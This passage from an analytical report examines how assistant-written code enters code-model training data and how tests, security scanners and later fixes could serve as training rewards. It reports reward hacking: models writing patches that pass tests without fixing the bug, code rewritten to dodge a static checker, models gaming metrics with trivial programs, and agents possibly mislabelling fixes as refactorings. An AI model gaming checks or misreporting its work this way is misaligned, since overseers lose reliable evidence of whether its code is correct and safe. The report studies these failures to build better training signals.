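None of these steps runs the function, so none catches the wrong answer for 1900. The auto-generation filter doesn't help either. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the previous version of the filter, which looked in the first five lines for phrases such as "this file is generated" that an assistant would not normally write. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the description of the full collection, lists a field for auto-generated files, with a warning that it may be unreliable, but none for AI authorship.

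The near-duplicate filter compares whole files, so if a hundred developers accept the same faulty function in a hundred otherwise different files, all hundred copies stay. Some collections also keep part of each group of similar files. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps about half. Cleaning and near-duplicate removal reduced its collection, downloaded up to October 2025, from about 7.8 billion files to 3.98 billion.

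A model can evaluate more than a file's form. *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a dataset built by first removing about 98% of the raw GitHub data, then using a model to score each remaining file on criteria that included freedom from logical errors. Such a model might detect the leap-year mistake if it has learned the rule and checks for it.

The simpler filters miss even deliberately harmful code. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested the filters from StarCoder2, the model trained on The Stack v2, on Poison Fountain code, which people publish to spoil AI training data. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code.

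Many known flaws remain in training data. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) checked The Stack v2 against the later history of public code. For 17% of the file versions, a newer version existed, and 17% of those newer versions fixed a bug. About 2.9% of the files therefore contained a bug that someone had already fixed elsewhere. Even the cleaned and deduplicated edition contained code vulnerable to 6,947 publicly catalogued security flaws. The study identified fixes by keywords in commit messages, so its bug estimates are rough. They also exclude bugs that nobody has found, which may be common because 58% of the files had never changed after creation.

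The Stack v2 dates from September 2023, so people probably wrote most of its faulty code without an assistant. Later collections contain more assistant-written code, but it is hard to tell how much more.

### How much public code assistants write

Researchers estimate the share by judging the style of the code or by searching for labels that assistants and developers leave behind.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-written code by its style. They collected Python functions that people had written, mostly from 2018, before capable coding models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. They trained the classifier on these closely matched human and AI examples. When they gave it a new AI function and a new human one, it rated the AI function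 as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

Researchers applied a classifier that detects AI-written code to 31 million functions from GitHub. By December 2024, AI had written an estimated 30.1% of the Python functions that US developers created or substantially changed. The estimate was 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India and 11.7% in China. The US estimate was about zero in 2020, which suggests that the classifier wasn't simply mistaking human code for AI code.

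Small error rates can distort such estimates. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If 20% of functions are AI-written, it flags 22%, which is close. If only 2% are AI-written, it flags 6.7%. Researchers can correct for error rates they know, but the rates may change as newer models write differently and people pick up habits from their assistants.

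Estimates that use labels are more recent and avoid guesswork about style. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) counted pull requests naming an agent as co-author across a million repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traceable AI use in 1,152 repositories, giving more weight to repositories with more regular contributors. Amplifying (2026), which tracks the public activity of coding agents, checked the 1,990 newest public GitHub pull requests for signs of an agent. An article reposted as Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) counted commits instead.

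| Source | What it counts | When | Assistant-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti and colleagues | Python functions by US developers | December 2024 | 30.1% |
| Conffab | public commits, all AI tools | March 2026 | about 5% |
| AI World | pull requests | May 2026 | 10% |
| *Comprehension Audits* | pull requests submitted | April–June 2026 | 16.8% |
| *Comprehension Audits* | lines in merged pull requests | April–June 2026 | 20.6% |
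| Amplifying | pull requests | 1 December 2026 | 17.8% |

All the label-based shares were rising quickly. AI World's figure had been 2% seven months earlier, and the share of merged lines in *Comprehension Audits* had been 11.1% in the previous quarter. Claude Code's share of public commits alone rose from 0.7% in late September 2025 to 4.5% in mid-March 2026.

Commit labels miss much of the code that assistants write. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents. A search for Claude's own account found 28,154 Claude Code commits, only 3.3% of the 850,157 found once they also searched for the text that Claude Code leaves in commit messages. GitHub Copilot's settings files appeared in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carried any trace of it. Cursor's settings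 files appeared in 28,909 projects, but no commits were labelled as Cursor's.

The results also depend on whether researchers search pull requests or commits. Codex dominates the pull request data but was nearly absent from commits. A count of pull requests alone would miss 79% of the projects or developers that Khosravani and Mockus identified as Claude Code adopters from commits. Even their combined search is incomplete, since it found 886,122 Claude Code commits in an archive from April 2026, while the article Conffab reposted reports 2.6 million in a single week of March.

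Some developers add comments that label code as AI-generated. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) used such comments to find 42,792 functions and similar pieces of code that AI had probably written. This method finds only code that developers chose to label. Labels can also overstate an assistant's share when a person wrote part of the labelled code.

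The estimates suggest that assistants now write at least a fifth of new code in active public projects, and possibly much more. The highest estimate is also the oldest, from before agents became common. It includes completions, which leave no label. *Code2Doc* (2025) cites industry reports that put AI's share of all code written in 2025 at 41%, but that figure includes private code, which public crawlers can't copy.

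Assist-written code makes up a smaller share of a training set than of new code, because most of the code in the set is older. Suppose a collection contains equal amounts of code from each of ten years, and assistants wrote none of the code from the first eight years, 20% from the ninth and 30% from the tenth. They would have written 5% of the whole collection. The share would be higher for a company that favours recent code so that its model knows current libraries.

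### What happens when models learn from models

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied the extreme case, in which each new model learns only from its predecessor's output. In this process, known as model collapse, errors accumulate, rare patterns disappear and the output drifts away from the original data, as Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) summarise in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*.

Chance alone can remove a rare pattern from training data. Suppose one function in 1,000 handles dates in an unusual but sound way, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 functions as training data for the next model, there is a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that the data contains no example of the unusual method.

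Old code mostly stays in public repositories, so assistant-written code mostly adds to it rather than replacing it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) found that collapse no longer occurs when model output accumulates alongside the original data in this way.

As a simple case, suppose each "model" is an estimate of average function length, calculated from a batch of examples. The first batch is real, and its estimate has an expected squared error of v. Each later batch comes from the latest estimate and adds a random error of the same size.

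If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and the expected squared error after n rounds is

nv.

If the batches accumulate, the newest one makes up only 1/n of the data in round n. It therefore shifts the average by only 1/n of its own error, which adds v/n² to the expected squared error. The total is

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds 1.65v. After ten rounds, the expected squared error is 10v with replacement and about 1.55v with accumulation.

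Regularly adding new real data also helps, according to research reviewed in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), and people still write a lot of new code. Public code is therefore much better protected than Shumailov's extreme case suggests, but not completely. The Stack v3 copies only the latest commit, so when an agent rewrites an old file, the human version drops out of the next snapshot. Averaging also cancels only random errors, so if every model leaves out the same security check, more data from those models won't restore it.

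### Experiments on code

Song and colleagues tested recursive training on four small coding models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, and the researchers trained the next version on 5,000 of them. They compared three ways of choosing the programs: no filter, a fixed check (such as whether the program compiles), and selection by the model's own scores. The table shows the share of problems solved on the first attempt in HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks. For each type of filter, it gives the variant with the best result after five rounds.

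| Model | Before | No filter | Fixed check | Model's own scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion weights) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion) | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama (7 billion) | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse under every approach. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks that don't depend on the model, but their results only partly support this. On the first set of problems, three of the four models did best with selection by their own scores. StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter on a second set, MBPP+.

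The fixed checks were weak, which may be why they helped so little. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of selected programs that ran rose from 33.4% to 89.8% when programs had to compile. But the leap-year function would pass that check too.

The paper's mathematics explains how a filter can stop working. If a model writes program c for task x with probability p(c | x), and a reviewer accepts it with probability r(x, c), the accepted programs follow the distribution

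q(c | x) = p(c | x) × r(x, c) ÷ Z(x),

where Z(x) is the overall acceptance rate for that task. If the reviewer accepts everything the model tends to write at the same rate, r equals Z and q equals p, so the filter changes nothing. Song and colleagues saw signs of this when one model judged its own work: its acceptance scores rose while its programs got worse. The same is true of developers who accept flawed and sound suggestions equally often.

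This experiment is closer to Shumailov's extreme case than to real training. None of the approaches mixed in human-written programs, so the original data didn't accumulate. Repeated training on 5,000 short programs might also damage a small model even if people wrote the programs. Training the same model on 5,000 human-written programs per round would show how much of the decline came from using its own output.

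*Chasing Shadows* (2025) describes a similar experiment over ten generations, starting with 50,000 Python samples and a model of half a billion weights. Each generation learned only from the previous one's output. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a piece of code less well. The original model's perplexity on the generated code rose in later generations and varied more from sample to sample. This shows that the code drifted away from what the original model had learned, but not whether it still worked or whether the programs had become more alike.

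Evidence on security is even less direct. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reports that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after a model was asked to improve the same code five times. The model's weights didn't change between rounds, so the study doesn't show what happens when a new model trains on the resulting code.

The evidence is better for one step of the loop, in which models repeat flaws from their training data. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, security experts who examined failures saw leading models reproduce vulnerable code from memory. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that every model it tested wrote insecure code, and it attributes common weaknesses to insecure patterns in the training data.

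The loop could also favour popular tools over better ones. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models lean heavily towards Python and widely used libraries (packages of ready-made code). If developers accept those choices, the next training set contains more examples of them, and new libraries are less likely to become common enough for models to suggest. The study describes this feedback loop as a risk but measured only the models' current preferences.

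Daniotti and colleagues, by contrast, found that when developers used AI for 30% of their functions, they tried 2.2% more new libraries and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. Both findings can be true, because an assistant might introduce a developer to a library she has never used while introducing thousands of others to the same one. But Daniotti and colleagues also report more combinations that nobody on GitHub had used before, so assistants don't only spread what is already popular.

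### A simple model of flaws in the corpus

Whether a flaw becomes more common over many rounds of training depends on how often assistants reproduce it. Suppose a share h of human-written functions has a certain flaw, assistants write a share s of new code, and the flaw is k times as common in assistant-written code as in the corpus, the code the models trained on. If k is 1.2 and 10% of the corpus has the flaw, 12% of new assistant-written code has it.

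When the current flaw rate in the corpus is f, the rate in new code is

(1 − s)h + skf.

If the new code becomes the next corpus, this is also the next value of f. The rate settles when the two values are equal, which gives

f = (1 − s)h ÷ (1 − sk),

as long as sk is below 1. With h at 10%, the flaw rate settles at:

| Assistants' share of new code | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5% | 10% | 10.5% |
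| 50% | 8.3% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 5.6% | 10% | 50% |

When k = 1, assistants reproduce the existing flaw rate, so it stays the same. They make the flaw more common when k is above 1 and rarer when it is below 1. The effect is small while people write most of the code, but it grows quickly as the human-written share falls. If sk reaches 1, the formula has no stable result, and the rate keeps rising until the formula's assumptions no longer hold.

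Keeping old code in the corpus protects against random errors, but here it only slows the effect of a consistent error, without changing the level at which the flaw rate settles. With s at 50% and k at 1.2, the flaw rate rises from 10% to 12.0% after three rounds if new code replaces the whole corpus each time, and to 10.6% if it replaces only a fifth.

k depends on every step between one corpus and the next, including filtering, training, acceptance, testing and review. Suppose a model writes a database query flaw at the same rate as its corpus, in 100 of 1,000 suggestions. If developers accept 40% of the unsafe queries and 34% of the safe ones, as in the earlier invented example, they keep 40 unsafe queries and 306 safe ones. The unsafe share is then 11.6%, and k is about 1.16. If tests and reviewers catch 30% of the unsafe queries before publication, 28 remain, which lowers the unsafe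 share to 8.4% and k to about 0.84.

### Which of these quantities researchers have measured

Researchers have measured s best, though their estimates span a wide range and they have no reliable way to count completions. For h, the closest figure is Jahanshahi and Mockus's estimate that 2.9% of files in The Stack v2 were missing a known bug fix. That estimate counts files instead of functions, covers only bugs that someone fixed, and doesn't separate human-written code from assistant-written code.

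Nobody appears to have measured k across a full round. Some studies compare agents' published code with human code, which gives a rough idea of k while the corpus is still mostly human. Xia and Miller's ratios for security weaknesses (1.14) and corrective changes (1.46) suggest a k above 1, but Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' comparison of newly introduced bugs suggests 1 or less. It is unclear whether k is above or below 1, and it probably differs from flaw to flaw.

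If Xia and Miller's ratios were values of k, a flaw rate of 10% would settle at 10.4% or 11.3% with assistants writing a fifth of new code, and at 11.6% or 18.5% with assistants writing half. These calculations assume k stays constant, but better models or stricter reviews could lower it.

An experiment could measure k for one flaw at a time. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) uses 16,899 pairs of one-line Java bugs and their fixes, and checks which versions appear in The Stack v2, so that researchers can compare a model's training data with its preferences. Researchers could go further by training two copies of a model on the same code, except that the unsafe database query would appear in 5% of the relevant examples for one copy and 10% for the other. They would then record how often each copy writes the unsafe query, and how often the query remains in the code published by developers who use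 that copy.

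## Adding tests, security checks and later outcomes to the signal

Acceptance records what a developer thought of the code when she pressed Tab. A company can add evidence that doesn't depend on her noticing a flaw. It can run the code, scan it for known weaknesses, or wait to see whether someone has to fix it. Labeling assistant-written code would also let people who build training sets treat it separately.

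### Running tests

The training system runs the model's code against tests and rewards the model either for passing all of them or in proportion to the share it passes. Tests can catch faults that a reader would skim over, such as the leap-year mistake, but only if they include a case that triggers the fault.

Vendors report using tests as a reward for agents. Cursor, for example, used them when Composer 2.5 had to rebuild deleted features. Completions are harder to test because many are fragments that can't run.

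When tests are incomplete, code can earn the reward without solving the problem. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, gave AI models 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, along with the tests and the start of the correct fix, and asked for patches that would pass without solving the problem. A task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the correct fix on extra inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced such a patch for 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for an average of 57.8%. One patch changed the security settings only for the exact file names in the test. Not every difference is a mistake, though. With Sonnet 5.5, the difference appeared on an input from the original bug report in only 21.8% of tasks.

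Those models had instructions to cheat, so Rajan also examined ordinary training data. An open coding agent had learned from thousands of attempts that its developers kept because they passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts whose text differed from the correct fix, and 19.4% produced a different result from that fix in a case the bug report described. An AI reviewer considered most of these differences harmless or unclear, but judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. One removed a login service's check for an encrypted connection. A second AI reviewer was stricter, and no person checked the verdicts.

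Better tests take work, and they can reject good code. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the bad patches, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the correct fix. Running each new test on a known correct solution catches this error, but only where such a solution exists. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. The maintainers of a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks.

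### Scanning for vulnerabilities

Ordinary tests rarely include an attack. A static analyser looks for weaknesses without running the code, for example by flagging any database command that contains a variable. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) rates a reward based on static analysis as quick to compute, although the code has to be complete enough to parse. More thorough analysers can take too long to check thousands of attempts at every training step, and many work only on code that compiles.

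The scan also has to score some programs differently from others to be useful in training. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) describes a reward that weights tests at 0.6 and the security analyser Bandit at 0.4. In its pilot evaluation, Bandit flagged no problems in any program, so they all earned the full 0.4 for security, and a model in training could learn nothing from that part of the reward.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replaced the analyser with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to spot vulnerabilities. An empty program would always count as safe, so their method, SecCoderX, also penalises code that is much shorter or longer than the original model's answer. For a 7-billion-parameter coding model, SecCoderX raised the average share of safe programs on two benchmarks from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the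 functionality score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. A combined score, which weights safe programs by how well they work, rose from 32.5% to 35.8%, whereas two earlier methods had lowered it to about 20%.

A third experiment shows how a security reward can rise while the code gets worse. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models with a reward that weighted unit tests and security equally. They compared a static-analysis reward called REAL, a learned scorer called SecCodePRM, and their own method, FALCON. In FALCON, a model writes scripts that attack the code, a sandbox records what happens, and fixed rules detect signs that the attack worked. For the log function, a script could send a message with a line break and check for a forged entry. The table shows the share of programs on held-out tasks that were both working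 and secure.

| Security reward | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

All six training rewards rose, but when the smaller model trained on REAL or SecCodePRM alone, its held-out results eventually fell while its reward kept rising. Combining the two didn't help, probably because neither checks what the code does when it runs. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025), which introduced REAL, acknowledges that REAL's detectors rely on approximations and don't cover every type of weakness.

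Running FALCON's attacks takes time, and the method misses any attack that the script-writing model doesn't generate. Le and colleagues also warn that reusing the same prepared attacks throughout training may make a model resistant only to those.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that models trained on a single automated measure can learn to game it, for example by writing trivial programs. Only 70 of the studies measured any aspect of quality besides the one they were trying to improve.

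The three research experiments used small or open models. Vendors publish only parts of their reward functions, so it is unclear how many use security checks in training.

### How large a penalty has to be

With a threshold of 25%, the unsafe database query from the earlier example gets an average reward of 0.15 and the safe one gets 0.09. Suppose a checker catches the flaw in half of the unsafe queries, and the company subtracts a penalty P each time. The unsafe query's average reward is then 0.15 − 0.5P, which is less than 0.09 when P is above 0.12. With a penalty of 0.20, the average falls to 0.05, so training favours the safe query.

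This assumes that the checker never flags a safe query. If it catches a share d of unsafe queries and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, the safe query earns more when

0.09 − fP > 0.15 − dP, or P > 0.06 ÷ (d − f).

The reward for the safe query must also be above zero, which requires P to be below 0.09 ÷ f. Otherwise the model does better by showing nothing. The first two rows below use invented error rates, and the others use averages that Le and colleagues measured across many kinds of flaw.

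| Checker | Flaws caught | False alarms | P must be above | P must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 50% | 0% | 0.12 | no limit |
| Some false alarms | 50% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 33.6% | 18.0% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 mini reading the code | 70.1% | 51.0% | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| FALCON's fixed rules | 97.4% | 2.3% | 0.06 | 3.9 |

With CodeQL, only a narrow range of penalties works. GPT-5 mini catches twice as many flaws, but no penalty works with it, because a penalty large enough to rank the safe query above the flawed one also makes the safe query not worth showing, given the false alarms. FALCON's figures cover only attacks that the benchmark supplied, so they don't include attacks that FALCON's own scripts would miss.

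The calculation also assumes that the checker's misses are random, but many checkers miss the same pattern every time. Suppose a checker flags the unsafe query only when the program builds it inside the call to the database. The model could then write:

```python
query = f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
cur.execute(query)
```

This version is just as dangerous, but the checker never flags it, so the number of alerts falls to zero. If developers accept it as often as the original, it earns the full 0.15, and no penalty makes the safe query more rewarding.

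False alarms can also break working code. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) gave models alerts from static analysers while the models wrote code, but did not train them on the alerts. On one benchmark, between 39% and 52% of the working programs that the analysers flagged were safe, according to an AI judge. On another, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the working programs that were insecure. On a third, the task required a server to accept connections from other machines, and an analyser flagged the setting that allowed this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. Penalising a model for such alerts during training would probably teach it to do the same.

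### Learning from later fixes, reverts and incidents

Some faults appear only after the code has been in use for weeks. To connect a later bug fix to the suggestion that caused the bug, a company could find the commit that added the repaired lines and match it to its log of suggestions. Xia and Miller did the first step in their comparison of agents and people, relying partly on Git's record of which commit last changed each line. They used the results to measure maintenance, not to train a model.

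Delay is a serious problem when training needs reactions to the current model. Xia and Miller tracked corrective changes at points up to 180 days after the merge. A company that updated its agent every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, would have deployed about 860 newer versions by day 180.

The company could instead train a separate model to predict which code will need a fix and use its predictions as an immediate reward. That would bring back the risk that the coding model learns to exploit the predictor's errors. Turning an old bug into a test is safer, and the test works on any version of the model. Once someone discovers the leap-year mistake, a test for 1900 can check every later attempt.

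Many faults never lead to a traceable fix. If only one unsafe query in ten led to one, and safe queries were never penalized, the penalty in the earlier example would have to exceed 0.60.

It can also be hard to identify which code was at fault. The repair for log injection adds a line without changing any existing ones, so a method that looks for changed lines can't identify the faulty code. A developer may also repair a sound function because another part of the program was sending it bad data. A revert is easier to trace when its message names the commit it undoes, but teams sometimes revert sound code because a release isn't ready. An incident report may record only that payments failed for an hour, so an engineer has to work out which change caused the failure.

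Vendors also can't see much of this history. An editor company may lose track of the code once the developer uploads it elsewhere. GitHub hosts many of the repositories, but it says it doesn't train on private ones stored there.

A reward based on fixes would have some of the same weaknesses as retention, since code that hides its errors gets fewer fixes. An agent that writes its own commit messages could also improve its record by describing a bug fix as a refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

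### Labelling assistant-written code

A label lets a company give assistant-written code less weight or require stronger evidence before including it, though it doesn't show whether the code is good. The most common label is a trailer, a line at the end of a commit message such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) used trailers, account names and email addresses to find 6,699 repositories with AI-written commits. A company that downloads only the latest files, as the crawler for The Stack v3 did, would lose these labels.

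Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found rules on AI contributions in 118 of 1,000 popular GitHub repositories. Of those 118, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required a person to oversee the work. Some of the rules apply only to "significant" or "meaningful" use, without defining either term.

The Linux kernel adopted a policy on AI-assisted code with version 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). According to the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, assisted contributions should include the trailer "Assisted-by: LLM", and AI agents must not add "Signed-off-by", with which a person takes legal responsibility for a change. The trailer originally named the model as well. A developer proposed removing the name because it gave AI companies free advertising.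 Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, asked other developers for their views and noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the trailers before applying patches. The shorter trailer still identifies assisted code, but a company can no longer use it to tell its own model's output from a competitor's.

Commits often lack labels crediting AI tools. In *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), only 31% of the 13,617 commits that mentioned an AI tool explicitly credited it with the work. Claude Code lets users replace its commit trailer with other text, and Cursor lets them turn its trailer off, according to *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026).

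Labels can also be wrong. It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft!* recounts that Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code added an optional Copilot trailer in March 2026 and turned it on by default in April. After that change, it credited Copilot even on commits by people who had disabled the editor's AI features. The developer responsible admitted the mistake and said he would restore the old default, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits*. Employer targets could also produce false labels by leading developers to add the trailer to code they typed themselves.

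Software can't reliably fill in the missing labels. Horikawa and colleagues removed the labels from commits in 1,226 repositories and tested whether detectors could still recognise agents' work. About 6% of the commits were known to come from agents. At best, a third of the commits that a detector flagged were known agent commits, though some of the rest may have been unlabelled agent work. The detectors relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. A detector that used only the code change scored 0.716, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

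A more detailed system would record the source of each line. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format that marks ranges of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can name the model and link to the conversation. It can also store a fingerprint of the text so software can recognise the code after someone moves it. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's coding agent Jules among the format's supporters. The format does not specify where tools should store the records, so a public repository might not contain them.

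Rather than remove all labelled code, the company would do better to run the same tests and security checks on every file it can, and use the labels to measure whether assistant-written code fails them more often. Suppose 300 of 1,000 new files come from assistants and 100 of those have labels. Removing the 100 leaves 200 assistant-written files among 900, so their share falls only from 30% to 22%. The company would also lose code from developers who disclosed their use of AI, including any they had carefully tested, while keeping unlabelled code from those who didn't.
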